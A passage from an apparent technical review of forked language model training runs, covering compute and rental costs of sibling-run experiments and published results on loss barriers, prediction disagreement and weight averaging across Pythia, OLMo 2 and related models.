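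Researchers have not agreed on how many siblings to run at each fork. Frankle and colleagues averaged over three initializations and three data orders for each network. For one language model run, a reasonable minimum is three siblings at each fork of the first sweep and five at the two forks on either side of the crossing. That would support a claim about that particular run's commitment point.

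A claim about when a model size commits requires several parents, each with its own curve. If three Pythia-160M parents committed at steps 8,000, 10,000 and 14,000, it would be fair to say that size commits roughly 6% to 10% of the way through the run. If they committed at 3,000, 10,000 and 60,000, an average would be misleading, because the timing would depend mostly on the individual run. PolyPythias ends at 410M, so the only parents available for larger sizes are the standard and deduplicated runs of each Pythia model.

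## Compute costs at different model sizes

Nearly all the cost of a sibling-run experiment comes from training the siblings. A basic version costs around ten thousand dollars for Pythia-160M and several million for OLMo 2 7B, mostly because OLMo 2 7B has more weights and trains on more tokens.

### Operations per run and per pair

The usual approximation for the number of operations in a full training run is

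$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of tokens, and an operation is one multiplication or addition. For each token, the model multiplies and adds about once per weight to make its prediction, which is two operations. Working out the gradients takes about four more. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, use the same formula to compare OLMo 2 with other models.

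The formula is less accurate for small models. Pythia-160M has only 85 million weights outside its embedding tables. One of those tables converts tokens to vectors by looking up rows, which takes no multiplication, so the formula overcounts compute by about a quarter. The formula also omits the work of comparing tokens with each other in the attention layers, which can add nearly as much at Pythia's sequence length, so the two errors roughly cancel.

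A sibling forked at fraction $f$ of the run trains only on the remaining tokens, so it uses $(1-f)C$ of compute, where $C$ is the compute for the full run. If the checkpoint is public, somebody else has already done the training before the fork. A pair of siblings therefore uses $2(1-f)C$, or $(1-f)C$ if the parent's finished model serves as one of them.

Using the parent in this way is safe only if a replay control ends close to it, with a barrier well below the threshold. But a full replay takes $(1-f)C$ of compute, as much as the sibling it would replace, so this approach saves compute only when one full replay is used to check several forks. A researcher could run one replay to the end from a fork near the expected commitment point, where a false barrier would do the most harm, and replay just a thousand steps at the other forks. For Pythia, each short replay takes 0.7% of $C$.

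Checking the finished model's quality is not enough to show that a rerun reproduced the original run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes reruns of 150M-parameter models from the public DataDecide suite. Losses logged during training did not reproduce from run to run, so the check required each finished rerun's held-out loss and average benchmark score to be within two standard deviations of the mean of three released runs. This is a sensible test of whether a rerun is a normal model of its kind, but a run with a completely different seed could also pass it.

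### Five fork points

The cost of a pair falls as the fork moves later, so the early forks, which are probably the most informative, are also the most expensive. Take one pair at each of five fork points: 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of the run. For Pythia, the nearest checkpoints are at about steps 128, 1,000, 7,000, 29,000 and 72,000. The total is

$$2\,(0.999+0.99+0.95+0.8+0.5)\,C\approx 8.5\,C.$$

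The three earliest forks take 69% of it. With three siblings at each fork, a more reasonable minimum, the total is 12.7$C$.

The table shows the compute needed for five pairs, calculated from each model's nominal size. The GPU-hours are based on each GPU performing $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU.

| Model | Tokens | Operations, one full run | Operations, five pairs | GPU-hours, five pairs |
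|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 300B | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1,700 |
| Pythia-410M | 300B | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 4,300 |
| Pythia-1B | 300B | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²² | 10,600 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 300B | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ | 73,000 |
| Pythia-12B | 300B | 2.2 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²³ | 127,000 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4T | 2.4 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10²³ | 141,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4T | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 990,000 |

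OLMo 2 1B takes more compute to fork than Pythia-12B, despite having a twelfth of the weights, because it was trained on thirteen times as many tokens. Studying how the commitment point depends on model size takes much less compute with the Pythia suite.

### GPU-hours that developers reported

The assumed speed is optimistic. Biderman and colleagues report how many hours each Pythia model took to train on A100s, the NVIDIA GPU generation before the H100. Dividing the operation count from the formula by those hours gives the speed the A100s actually reached.

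Ai2's paper on OLMo 2 (Walsh and colleagues) reports energy instead of GPU-hours, giving 131 megawatt-hours for the 7B model's GPUs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports both for Olmo 3 7B, the successor to that model, and its figures imply an average of about 0.61 kilowatts per H100. At that power, OLMo 2 7B would have taken about 214,000 H100-hours. This is plausible, since the same paper reports 246,513 hours for the base of Olmo 3 7B, including some fine-tuning.

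| Model | GPU-hours, one run | Share of peak speed | H100-hours at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1,030 (A100) | 25% | 325 |
| Pythia-410M | 2,540 (A100) | 26% | 800 |
| Pythia-1B | 4,830 (A100) | 33% | 1,520 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 33,500 (A100) | 33% | 10,600 |
| Pythia-12B | 72,300 (A100) | 27% | 22,800 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 214,000 (H100) | 22% | 214,000 |

The last column assumes that an H100 would reach the same share of its peak throughput as the developers' GPUs did. On that assumption, the real figure is 1.2 to 1.8 times the one in the first table. Newer software might reach a higher share than the Pythia runs did, but a researcher restarting someone else's code is unlikely to beat the people who wrote it by much.

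#### Why small models waste more of the hardware

A GPU reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large matrices. It can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory, and in a large multiplication it uses each fetched number many times. Small models have smaller matrices, so the GPU spends more of its time fetching.

Each training step also has delays that do not shrink with the model. The GPUs must exchange gradients and sometimes wait for the CPU. Walsh and colleagues found that the programming language's routine memory clean-up slowed training noticeably, because the processes did it at different times and the slowest held up the others. They fixed this by making every process clean up at the same time. Pythia-160M trained on 32 GPUs at about 0.8 seconds per step, so a delay of 0.1 seconds per step would have taken an eighth of the training time.

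Ai2's energy figures show the same tendency over a wider range of sizes. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na et al., 2025) lists energy use for models from 20 million to 13 billion parameters. With operations estimated as $6ND$, the 20M model used about four times as much energy per operation as OLMo 2 7B, and the 150M model used 1.7 times as much. The trend is not smooth, since the 700M model used only 1.2 times as much but the larger original OLMo-1B used 1.8 times as much. Differences in GPU-hours may well be larger, because a waiting GPU draws much less power but still costs rent. During OLMo 2 7B's training, power fell from over 600 watts per GPU to just over 100 whenever the program saved a checkpoint.

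The Pythia-12B row shows that large models can be inefficient too. The model and its optimizer state don't fit together on one 40-gigabyte A100, so several GPUs have to share them and spend time communicating.

At small model sizes, giving each sibling fewer GPUs and training several siblings side by side uses the hardware more efficiently. A Pythia-160M sibling on a single eight-GPU machine would take about 40 hours at the share of peak throughput in the table, and probably somewhat less, since each GPU would have more work per step.

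### Rental prices in late 2026

GPU rental prices rose during 2026, so older cost estimates are too low. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand H100 price from \$3.85 to \$4.50 an hour on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Market averages are lower. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian-language news report, cites Silicon Data figures of just under \$2 an hour for an H100 in January and close to \$3 in August. Another data provider, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, measured a 35% rise since January.

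Large monthly leases can cost less still. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports an October bid of 88,000 yuan per machine per month from a buyer in Beijing. If each machine has eight GPUs, as the report's other figures imply, that is about 15 yuan per GPU-hour, or just over \$2. But the buyer wanted at least 16 machines, and a renter on a monthly lease also pays for idle hours.

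The costs below assume the on-demand price of \$4.50, since a researcher who needs a few machines for a few weeks will probably pay that. At \$3, they would be a third lower.

| Model | Five pairs, assumed speed | Five pairs, developers' speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | \$7,600 | \$12,000 |
| Pythia-410M | \$20,000 | \$31,000 |
| Pythia-1B | \$48,000 | \$58,000 |
| Pythia-6.9B | \$330,000 | \$400,000 |
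| Pythia-12B | \$570,000 | \$870,000 |
| OLMo 2 1B | \$640,000 | about \$2 million |
| OLMo 2 7B | \$4.5 million | \$8.2 million |

The \$2 million figure for OLMo 2 1B is a rough estimate based on the energy used by the original OLMo-1B, scaled up from 3 to 4 trillion tokens. It assumes the same power per GPU as Olmo 3 7B.

These totals leave out failed runs and tests. Morrison and colleagues report that experiments and failed runs took 82% of all GPU-hours in the development of Olmo 3, and 68.5% for the pretraining stage alone. A sibling-run experiment should need far less compute for these, because the training recipe is already settled. But a first attempt at restarting another group's run will probably go wrong at least once, so it would be sensible to hold a quarter to a third of the budget in reserve.

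### Storage and interpolation

A checkpoint that can restart training takes about 14 bytes per weight: 4 for the weight, 8 for Adam's two running averages and 2 for a 16-bit working copy. That is 2.2 gigabytes for Pythia-160M, 98 for OLMo 2 7B and 168 for Pythia-12B. An experiment with five pairs of Pythia-12B siblings needs to keep only the five starting checkpoints, one restart file per sibling and the ten finished models, which take about 3 terabytes in total. Storing them costs about \$75 a month at an assumed price of \$0.025 per gigabyte per month.

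Saving each sibling every thousand steps, the interval used for Pythia, would produce about 1,200 checkpoints. For Pythia-12B, these would take about 200 terabytes with optimizer states and cost \$5,000 a month to store. The barrier measurements don't need optimizer states, so keeping them only for each sibling's latest checkpoint would cut storage by more than two thirds.

The training text also takes up storage. The Pile's 334 billion tokens fit in about 0.7 terabytes at two bytes each. OLMo 2's vocabulary is too large for two-byte token IDs, so its 4 trillion tokens take about 16 terabytes at four bytes each. The GPUs need fast access to the tokens throughout the run.

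Measuring a barrier takes very little compute by comparison. Evaluating a model takes two operations per weight per token, while training takes six. Testing sixteen mixtures of two Pythia-12B models on 2 million tokens each takes about $8\times10^{17}$ operations, or half a GPU-hour at the assumed speed. Loading and mixing the weights may take longer than the evaluation. There is therefore no reason to test fewer mixtures or fewer pairs of siblings to save compute.

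### Ways to save

#### Ready-made siblings

Measuring barriers between the public Pythia-160M runs that share a random start replaces the earliest fork, which uses the most compute. This saves 2$C$ of the 8.5$C$.

Researchers can use existing sibling runs to study only the noise and fork points that the runs' developers chose. These runs are also small, because van der Wal and colleagues limited PolyPythias to 410M parameters to leave enough compute for more seeds.

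OLMo 2 includes larger siblings, but only from very late forks. Ai2 annealed the 7B model three times on 50 billion tokens, and the 13B and 32B models three times on 100 billion, with a different data order each time. It also annealed each of the two larger models a fourth time, on 300 billion tokens. If the separate runs are available to download, they extend the test of late siblings to 32B parameters without new training. Training one more annealing sibling at 7B would cost about \$12,000.

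#### Short continuations

Stopping each sibling early saves the most compute on long runs. If each sibling trains for 20,000 steps after the fork and then anneals for 5,000, five pairs use 1.7$C$ for Pythia instead of 8.5$C$. For OLMo 2 7B, whose whole run is nearly a million steps, they use only about 0.26$C$.

A continuation of 25,000 steps is less than 3% of the full run for OLMo 2 7B but 17% for Pythia, so it is more likely to miss a barrier that would have appeared later in OLMo 2 7B. A sensible compromise is to train one pair forked early to the end of the run and measure its barrier along the way. If the barrier stops changing well before the end, short continuations at the other forks are easier to justify.

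Stopping early is safer when the siblings have already separated. If a pair forked at step 128 has a barrier of several nats after 20,000 steps, another 120,000 steps will probably not remove it. But some pruned image classifiers lost an early barrier before the end of training, so at least one such pair should run to completion.

#### Bisection

The invented example in the previous section placed the commitment point between steps 2,000 and 16,000 of Pythia-160M. Testing all 13 checkpoints between those steps with one pair each would take about 24$C$. The four forks of the bisection take 7.5$C$, which is still nearly as much as the original five pairs, because all four start early and have most of training left to run.

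Bisection can miss a barrier that disappears and comes back. It also takes longer, because each round has to wait for the one before, while all 13 forks could run at the same time. At 160M, four rounds would take about a week with one machine per sibling. The last round uses about 1.9$C$ and, as in that example, may add little.

#### Small models trained afresh

A researcher can also train a new parent. This takes another $C$ of compute, but the researcher can then save the optimizer state at any step and keep the learning rate constant until annealing.

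Small parents need little enough compute for this to be a serious alternative. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compared two 350M-parameter models trained on the same $10^{10}$ bytes of text in the same order. Each took about 57 to 61 hours to train on one machine with an NVIDIA GB10, a desktop chip. Training a similar parent and five pairs of siblings would take one of these machines a little over three weeks. On rented H100s, a 410M-parameter parent and its five pairs would cost under \$1,000 in total, with the parent trained on 8.2 billion tokens, about the optimal amount for its size under the Chinchilla scaling law.

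A run this short is less realistic, since Pythia-410M trained on 37 times as much text. If a short run commits 10% of the way through training, a long run may commit at a similar fraction of training, after a similar number of steps, or at neither point. Warmup also takes up a larger share of a short run unless the researcher shortens the warmup.

Some evidence suggests that small models are a reasonable guide to larger ones. Van der Wal and colleagues found that linguistic information develops along similar trajectories in PolyPythias models of different sizes, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 depending on the measure. However, those models ranged only from 14M to 410M parameters, and linguistic information could develop on the same timetable at every size even if basins did not. They also found that weight statistics from the 31M, 70M and 160M models helped to predict which 410M runs would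 do badly, but those from the 14M model were nearly useless. A researcher training a new parent should therefore probably not use the smallest model possible.

### Designs for three budgets

Costs for the designs below are based on H100-hours calculated from the developers' own training speeds, at \$4.50 per H100-hour, and exclude any reserve for failed runs. A "first sweep" means three siblings, including one replay, at each of steps 256, 2,000, 16,000 and 72,000.

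| Budget | Training | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Pythia-160M, one parent: three siblings at steps 2,000 and 16,000 | 1,800 | \$8,000 |
| Medium | Pythia-160M, three parents: first sweep and bisection | 24,500 | \$110,000 |
| | Pythia-410M, one parent: first sweep | 8,100 | \$36,000 |
| Large | Everything in the medium design | 32,600 | \$147,000 |
| | Pythia-1B: first sweep | 15,400 | \$69,000 |
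| | Pythia-6.9B: first sweep | 107,000 | \$480,000 |
| | New 1B parent with a constant learning rate: parent and first sweep | 16,900 | \$76,000 |
| | OLMo 2 7B: five pairs of short continuations | 55,000 | \$250,000 |

A researcher with about \$10,000 would do best to add two forks to the siblings that already exist. The public Pythia-160M runs give the barrier at step 0, and the new siblings would give it at 1.4% and 11% (step 16,000) of the run. If the barrier is large at step 0 and absent at step 16,000, the commitment point is in the first ninth of training, which would be a new result for a language model of this kind. If there is still a barrier at step 16,000, the early commitment found in small image classifiers does not carry over, and the next fork should be much later. Either result would apply to only one parent.

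A medium budget of about \$150,000 should go first to more parents. The cost of each 160M parent covers four rounds of bisection with three siblings at each fork, plus two more siblings at each of the two forks that bracket the crossing. The 410M sweep then gives a rough comparison between sizes. A researcher who cares more about the mechanism than about size could put the same \$36,000 toward a new 160M parent with a constant learning rate and a full bisection, which together would cost about \$38,000.

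A large budget of about \$1 million is enough to compare sizes from 160M to 6.9B on the same data. The new 1B parent is the most important addition for its price. If its curve resembles the public Pythia-1B's, the falling learning rate is a less likely explanation for the timing. The short OLMo 2 7B pairs would test a model trained for much longer, if its early checkpoints include the optimizer state or the researcher can rebuild it.

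Spending the whole \$1 million budget on OLMo 2 7B would be a mistake because it would not cover two sibling runs. At the training speed its developers reached, one sibling forked early and trained to the end would cost about \$960,000.

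## What forked language model runs have shown so far

No published work appears to measure how the loss barrier changes with the fork point during language model pretraining. At least one paper measures barriers between pretraining siblings, but only for a single fork late in the run. Another forked small language models at four points, but compared the siblings' predictions and weights instead of measuring the loss barrier between them. Several groups have averaged models that started from a shared checkpoint and found that the averages work well, mostly after late forks. The recent survey by Barez and colleagues illustrates the forking experiment with Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers, not a language model.

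### Barriers at one late fork

In *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026) built a large family of related language models so that they could train another network to generate the weights of new ones. They trained one GPT-2-style parent at each of three sizes (51M, 124M and 355M parameters) for 85% of its run. They then made 100 copies of each parent and trained every copy for the remaining 15% on its own mixture of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. The copies kept the parent's optimizer state, and the learning-rate schedule continued without a new warmup.

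Most of the copies differ in the text they train on after the fork. Twenty of each hundred are siblings in a stricter sense. They form five groups of four, and the copies in each group train on a single kind of text, such as French, and differ only in random seed. This gives 30 matched pairs at each size. Biggs and colleagues report barriers along straight lines between branches. They also combine the networks without first matching up their internal units, a step they consider unnecessary for copies of one parent.

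Their generator also suggests that the copies share a basin. It describes each model by its position along the 50 main directions in which the hundred copies differ, so every model it produces is a weighted combination of the trained ones, possibly with some negative weights. Biggs and colleagues ran these combinations with no further training and compared each with a model actually trained on the same mixture of text. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, differed by 4.1% to 5.1% on average, a difference in loss of about 0.04 to 0.05 nats. Li and Shen's barriers between separate Pythia runs were 3.7 to 9.9 nats.

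As with OLMo's annealing runs, a fork this late provides little evidence about when the parents committed. But the runs are short enough to repeat with earlier forks, since the 355M model trains on only about 7 billion tokens. At the optimistic training speed used for the cost estimates above, a new parent and five pairs of siblings would take about 100 H100-hours, or \$450.

The same models also show how much the content of the text matters compared with its order. Among the twenty copies that trained on a single kind of text, the kind of text explained more than 85% of the variance in their weights. Copies trained on the same kind moved away from the parent in similar directions, while copies trained on different kinds moved nearly at right angles to each other. The differences in content were extreme, so the share would be smaller for fresh text from the parent's own source. Still, a fork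 that changes the mixture of text may mostly measure the effect of that change.

### Forks at four points in byte-level models

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, by Siamak Ravanbakhsh, David Nitchi and Khang Ngo, comes closest to the full experiment. They trained language models of six sizes, from 0.8 million to 170 million parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The models read text one byte at a time instead of in tokens. Each run lasted for 200 bytes per parameter, and they forked it after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per parameter, or 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of the run. For the largest model, the first fork comes at about step 650 of 130,000, and step 650 is close to the same fraction of a Pythia run.

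Each sibling resumed from the parent's saved weights and optimizer state, with no new warmup, and trained on the same remaining text in a new order. The parent's own continuation served as the other sibling. The learning rate stayed constant from the end of an 18-step warmup until 80% of the run and then decayed. All four forks fall in the constant stretch, so they start at the same learning rate, which isn't possible with Pythia's cosine schedule. Later forks still have fewer steps left, with 99.5% of the run remaining after the first fork and 37.5% after the last.

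#### Measuring disagreement by pooling predictions

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo compared siblings by their predictive spread, the loss saved by pooling their predictions. To pool two models, they average the logarithms of the probabilities that the models give to each possible next byte, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. If the models agree, the pool is identical to both of them and saves nothing. If they disagree, the pool does better than the two models do on average. For models that assign probabilities $q_A$ and $q_B$, the saving is

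$$\rho=\tfrac12\big(L(q_A)+L(q_B)\big)-L(q_{\text{pool}})=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sum_y\sqrt{q_A(y)\,q_B(y)}\Big].$$

Suppose only two bytes are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other gives 60% and 40%. The sum of square roots is 0.735 + 0.2, or 0.935, and the spread is 0.067 nats.

They then divided the spread between siblings by the spread between two runs of the same size with different initial weights and data orders. This ratio, the retained share of spread $R$, is 1 if siblings disagree as much as two unrelated runs and 0 if they make identical predictions. The table gives $R$ at the end of training, on held-out FineWeb-Edu text.

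| Parameters | Fork at 0.5% | Fork at 2.5% | Fork at 12.5% | Fork at 62.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8M | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 2.7M | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 6.3M | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 21M | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 50M | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 170M | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Siblings from the first fork disagree nearly as much as unrelated runs. Even siblings that share 62.5% of their training disagree a quarter to two fifths as much as unrelated runs. The smallest model's ratio above 1 is probably due to chance, since each size has only one parent, one sibling per fork and one unrelated run for comparison. It cannot mean that sharing a history makes models more different in general.

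The last column rises steadily from 2.7M parameters upwards. Between that size and 170M, spread between unrelated runs falls by 44%, but spread between the latest siblings falls by only 13%. So in relative terms, more of a larger model's outcome was still undetermined at 62.5% of its run. If larger models settled earlier, we would expect the opposite. However, five parents are not enough to establish a trend, and it could stop or reverse at the sizes people use.

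#### The fitted law

To summarize the results, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a power law to the share of spread that siblings lose by sharing part of their training. On recently published web text, the law is

$$1-R\approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445},$$

where $b$ is the fork point and $T$ the length of the run. For a fork halfway through, $0.5^{0.445}$ is 0.735, and multiplying by 0.857 gives 0.63. Siblings that share the first half of training therefore lose about 63% of the spread and keep 37%. On FineWeb-Edu text the fit is almost the same, with a coefficient of 0.846 and an exponent of 0.467.

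The law describes only the forks tested, and it breaks down at the end of training. Siblings forked at the last step are the same model and must lose all their spread, but the formula gives a loss of only 86%. The experiments also did not include a fork at step 0. The public Pythia-160M runs that share initial weights but differ in data order could fill that gap without new training. Dividing their spread by the spread between ordinary PolyPythias seeds of the same size would show how much of the spread remains when runs share only their starting point.

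#### Weight correlations

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the final weights of each parent and sibling, parameter by parameter. Over all the weights, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.58 for the first fork and from 0.94 to 0.97 for the last. Without the embeddings, output layer and normalization factors, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 for the first fork and from 0.92 to 0.96 for the last. The second set of correlations is more informative about the network's internal matrices, because a few groups of unusually variable weights can dominate the overall correlation.

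From these numbers we can roughly estimate how much averaging two siblings would shrink their weights. If two lists of weights each average near zero and have the same typical size and a correlation of $r$, their midpoint has a typical size of $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$ times the original. Averaging two siblings from the first fork would shrink the internal weights by about a quarter, because much of what training added to one sibling is unrelated to what it added to the other. Averaging two siblings from the last fork would shrink them by 1% to 2%.

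It would therefore be surprising if siblings from the first fork had no barrier, and mildly surprising if siblings from the last had a large one. But neither correlation nor spread can replace measuring the barrier. Frankle and colleagues found connected image classifiers that were separated by more than half the distance they had travelled in training. These models also normalize their internal signals, which may compensate for some of the shrinkage. The paper reports correlations but not barriers. Anyone with the finished checkpoints could quickly calculate the barriers for all 24 pairs, since this needs no new training.

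Two differences from Pythia would limit what those barriers show. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained the internal matrices with Muon, a newer optimizer than Adam, and Kwok and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer affected how easily image classifiers separate. The runs also used only 200 bytes of training data per parameter, or about 50 tokens at roughly four bytes per token. Pythia-160M used nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

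#### Trying to push late siblings apart

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also rewarded the sibling for disagreeing with its parent. They forked the 2.7M model at 62.5% of the run. At full strength, the reward raised the spread between parent and sibling from 0.0075 to 0.0204 bits per byte, but it also raised the mean loss of the two models by 0.0123 bits, which cancelled almost all of the gain from pooling. Two unrelated runs had a spread of 0.0303 bits with no such penalty. In models of up to 50M parameters, the reward raised the spread two to three times, and the rise in loss cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain.

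Unrelated runs produce models that are equally good but quite different. A sibling forked 62.5% of the way through training and rewarded for being different did not reach such a model in the training it had left. This comes closer to showing commitment than the spread among ordinary siblings alone, since those could be similar only because nothing pushed them apart. A different reward or a longer continuation might still have succeeded.

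### What a gradual law means for a commitment point

A power law has no step at which siblings suddenly become alike. Doubling the shared fraction of training multiplies the lost share by about 1.36, whether the fork moves from 1% to 2% of the run or from 20% to 40%. If someone tried to read a commitment point off this curve, the threshold would decide the result almost entirely:

| Share of spread lost | Fork point at which the law reaches it |
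|---|---|
| 25% | 6% of the run |
| 50% | 30% |
| 75% | 74% |

A parent may well have a commitment point, in the sense that the barrier between its siblings vanishes, but the siblings' predictions would still depend on chance well afterwards.

The gradual law doesn't make a sharp fall in the barrier less likely, though. In Frankle and colleagues' runs, the distance between siblings also shrank smoothly while the barrier disappeared, and spread could do the same. Two models in one basin can disagree by varying amounts, so disagreement could keep changing gradually through a fork point where siblings stop crossing into separate basins.

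Four forks could also miss a sudden drop in the spread itself. There is no fork between 12.5% and 62.5% of the run, and the fitted line is typically off by about 17% of the lost share, so a fall concentrated around, say, 30% would look much the same as a steady one. The obvious next forks for these models are at about 25% and 40%.

When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also looked at shorter training budgets, a formula that treated the fork point and the length of training separately fitted better than one that used only their ratio. A fork at 10% of a short run is therefore not equivalent to a fork at 10% of a long one, at least for spread. If barriers behave similarly, a commitment point measured on a small budget would not carry over directly to Pythia or OLMo, whether it is expressed as a percentage of the run or as a number of steps.

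### Averages of siblings forked at the end of pretraining

The best-known practical use of sibling runs is to average their weights, as Ai2 does with OLMo 2's annealing runs. Walsh and colleagues tested this on six candidate text mixtures, and for each one the average of three runs matched or beat the best single run.

This is good evidence that the siblings share a basin. If a high barrier separated them, a point between them would be a poor model, as Li and Shen found for midpoints between unrelated Pythia runs. The result held for six mixtures, so a lucky combination is unlikely.

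But an average tests only one point, and the average of three models lies inside the triangle they form, not on the line between any two of them. The comparison also used benchmark scores, which, like classification error, can hold steady while the loss rises, so it could miss a barrier of a few hundredths of a nat. The annealing runs for OLMo 2 1B are public, so anyone can check for a barrier by measuring the loss along the three lines between them.

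#### Trajectory Soup

In *Trajectory Soup* (2026), Huang, Tian and colleagues, who work mainly at the language model developer Ant Group, tried to get more out of mid-training. In their experience, a model improves quickly during a single mid-training run, then levels off and eventually gets worse at some tasks. They therefore forked several shorter runs from one pretrained checkpoint and combined them.

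Huang and colleagues' siblings differ more than OLMo's do. Each one changes the data order, learning rate, batch size, schedule or optimizer but uses the same source of text. They kept a sibling only if its training loss was within 1% of the baseline's. They then averaged the best checkpoints within each run to reduce noise from individual training steps, and found that the main directions in which five of these runs had moved overlapped only weakly.

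One study mixed the averaged models from two of its runs in different proportions at several points in training. The best mixture had a lower validation loss than either model alone. The study's full method gives every run equal weight in the final average. For the same total number of training tokens, that average beat the best one taken from a single long run, and it kept its lead after fine-tuning.

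A dip in loss on the line between two models makes a hump on that line unlikely, and the dip occurred even though the siblings had moved in mostly different directions. This is still weaker evidence than a barrier measurement, because the reported result is for the best mixture, while a barrier depends on the worst one. The ends of the line are also averages of several checkpoints, which may be easier to connect than the raw final models that a sibling-run experiment would normally compare.

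#### How much an average should gain

Huang and colleagues explain their result with a model in which the siblings all lie in one smooth bowl. If the loss near the bottom is quadratic, with its curvature given by a matrix $H$, the midpoint of two siblings satisfies

$$L\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_A+\theta_B}{2}\right)=\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)-\tfrac18\,(\theta_A-\theta_B)^{\!\top}H\,(\theta_A-\theta_B).$$

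The last term is never negative at a minimum, so the averaged model's loss is no higher than the siblings' mean loss. The improvement is larger when the siblings are further apart in directions where the loss rises steeply. The formula also explains why averaging checkpoints from a single run can only help so much. It can remove the random movement within that run, but not the offset the run acquired early on, which every checkpoint shares. Siblings have different offsets, which partly cancel when averaged. With $N$ independent siblings, the excess loss from these offsets falls to $1/N$ of its original size.

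The good results from averaging in OLMo and Trajectory Soup support the assumption that the averaged models lie in one bowl. Early forks would test that assumption. If a ridge separated two siblings, the formula would fail and their average would be worse than either model.

Predictive spread gives another way to judge a weight average. If a network's outputs (before conversion to probabilities) changed linearly with the weights between the siblings, the midpoint would make the same predictions as the pool that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use. Its loss would then be the siblings' mean loss minus their spread. For the 2.7M model forked at 62.5%, that would be 1.5346 bits per byte, against a mean of 1.5421. If the midpoint's actual loss were close to this value, the siblings would be near enough for the network to behave almost linearly between them. If it were higher, the difference would measure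 how much averaging weights loses compared with pooling predictions, and it could show a problem growing before any barrier appears. This follows from the definitions, but apparently nobody has tried it on forked pretraining runs.

### Does more pretraining make models easier to mix?

Finding when weight averaging stops working requires varying how much training the models share, which experiments on late siblings alone don't do. Li, Gururangan and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022). They trained a shared model, copied it, and trained each copy on text from one domain, such as legal or medical writing. Pooling the copies' predictions worked for a wide range of shared training, but averaging their weights worked badly unless the copies had shared a phase of training first. The copies differed in their training text as well as by chance, so either could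 have caused a failed average.

Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, made a similar comparison with the OLMo 2 architecture and much more training. They pretrained 1B models on 20 billion to 400 billion tokens, and also used Ai2's 1B and 7B models (4 trillion tokens) and 13B model (5 trillion). From each starting model, they trained copies on different kinds of text, mostly for 20 billion tokens, and tested mixtures of two copies in steps of 0.1.

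They compared the mixtures' benchmark scores with a straight line between the scores of the two ends, much as the sloped baseline does for loss. For pairs that included a copy trained on mathematics, the results were:

| Pretraining before the fork | Model size | Mixtures compared with the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 20B tokens | 1B | Below |
| 400B tokens | 1B | Close to it |
| 4T tokens | 1B | Slightly above |
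| 4T tokens | 7B | Clearly above |
| 5T tokens | 13B | Clearly above |

Copies of a longer-trained model were thus easier to mix, as one would expect if basins become fixed during pretraining. Even the mixtures from the 20-billion-token model did not fail outright. A mixture can score below the straight line between the scores of its two source models and still score higher than the worse one, and none of these results resembles the collapse seen when unrelated models are mixed.

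However, the shorter-trained models may have mixed less well simply because the continuation changed them more, relative to what they had already learned. A continuation of 20 billion tokens doubles the total for a model trained on only 20 billion, but adds 5% for one trained on 400 billion and 0.5% for one trained on 4 trillion. Borodin and colleagues also started each continuation at the final learning rate of the pretraining run before it. Their 1B starting models are not checkpoints of one parent, because each token budget up to 400 billion had its own run with a complete learning-rate schedule. This makes the starting models cleaner to compare, but it also means the table does not show when any one run committed.

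#### Fine-tuned siblings

In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Qin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from successive stages of pretraining separately on two tasks, then measured the loss on the straight line between the two resulting models. The task pairs included MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) with SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), and MNLI with QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing). Models fine-tuned for different tasks from early checkpoints were not connected, but more pretraining gradually brought their low-loss regions closer together.

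This agrees with Borodin and colleagues but appears to conflict with Kwok and colleagues, who found higher barriers when they fine-tuned later OLMo-1B checkpoints. The two kinds of experiment test different things. Copies trained on different tasks have to move in different directions, and a longer-trained model may need to move less to learn each task. Kwok and colleagues' copies had the same task and separated only because of a small disturbance, so their barriers reflect how much fine-tuning amplifies that disturbance. A sibling-run experiment with reordered text is closer to Kwok and colleagues' setup, but takes place during pretraining.

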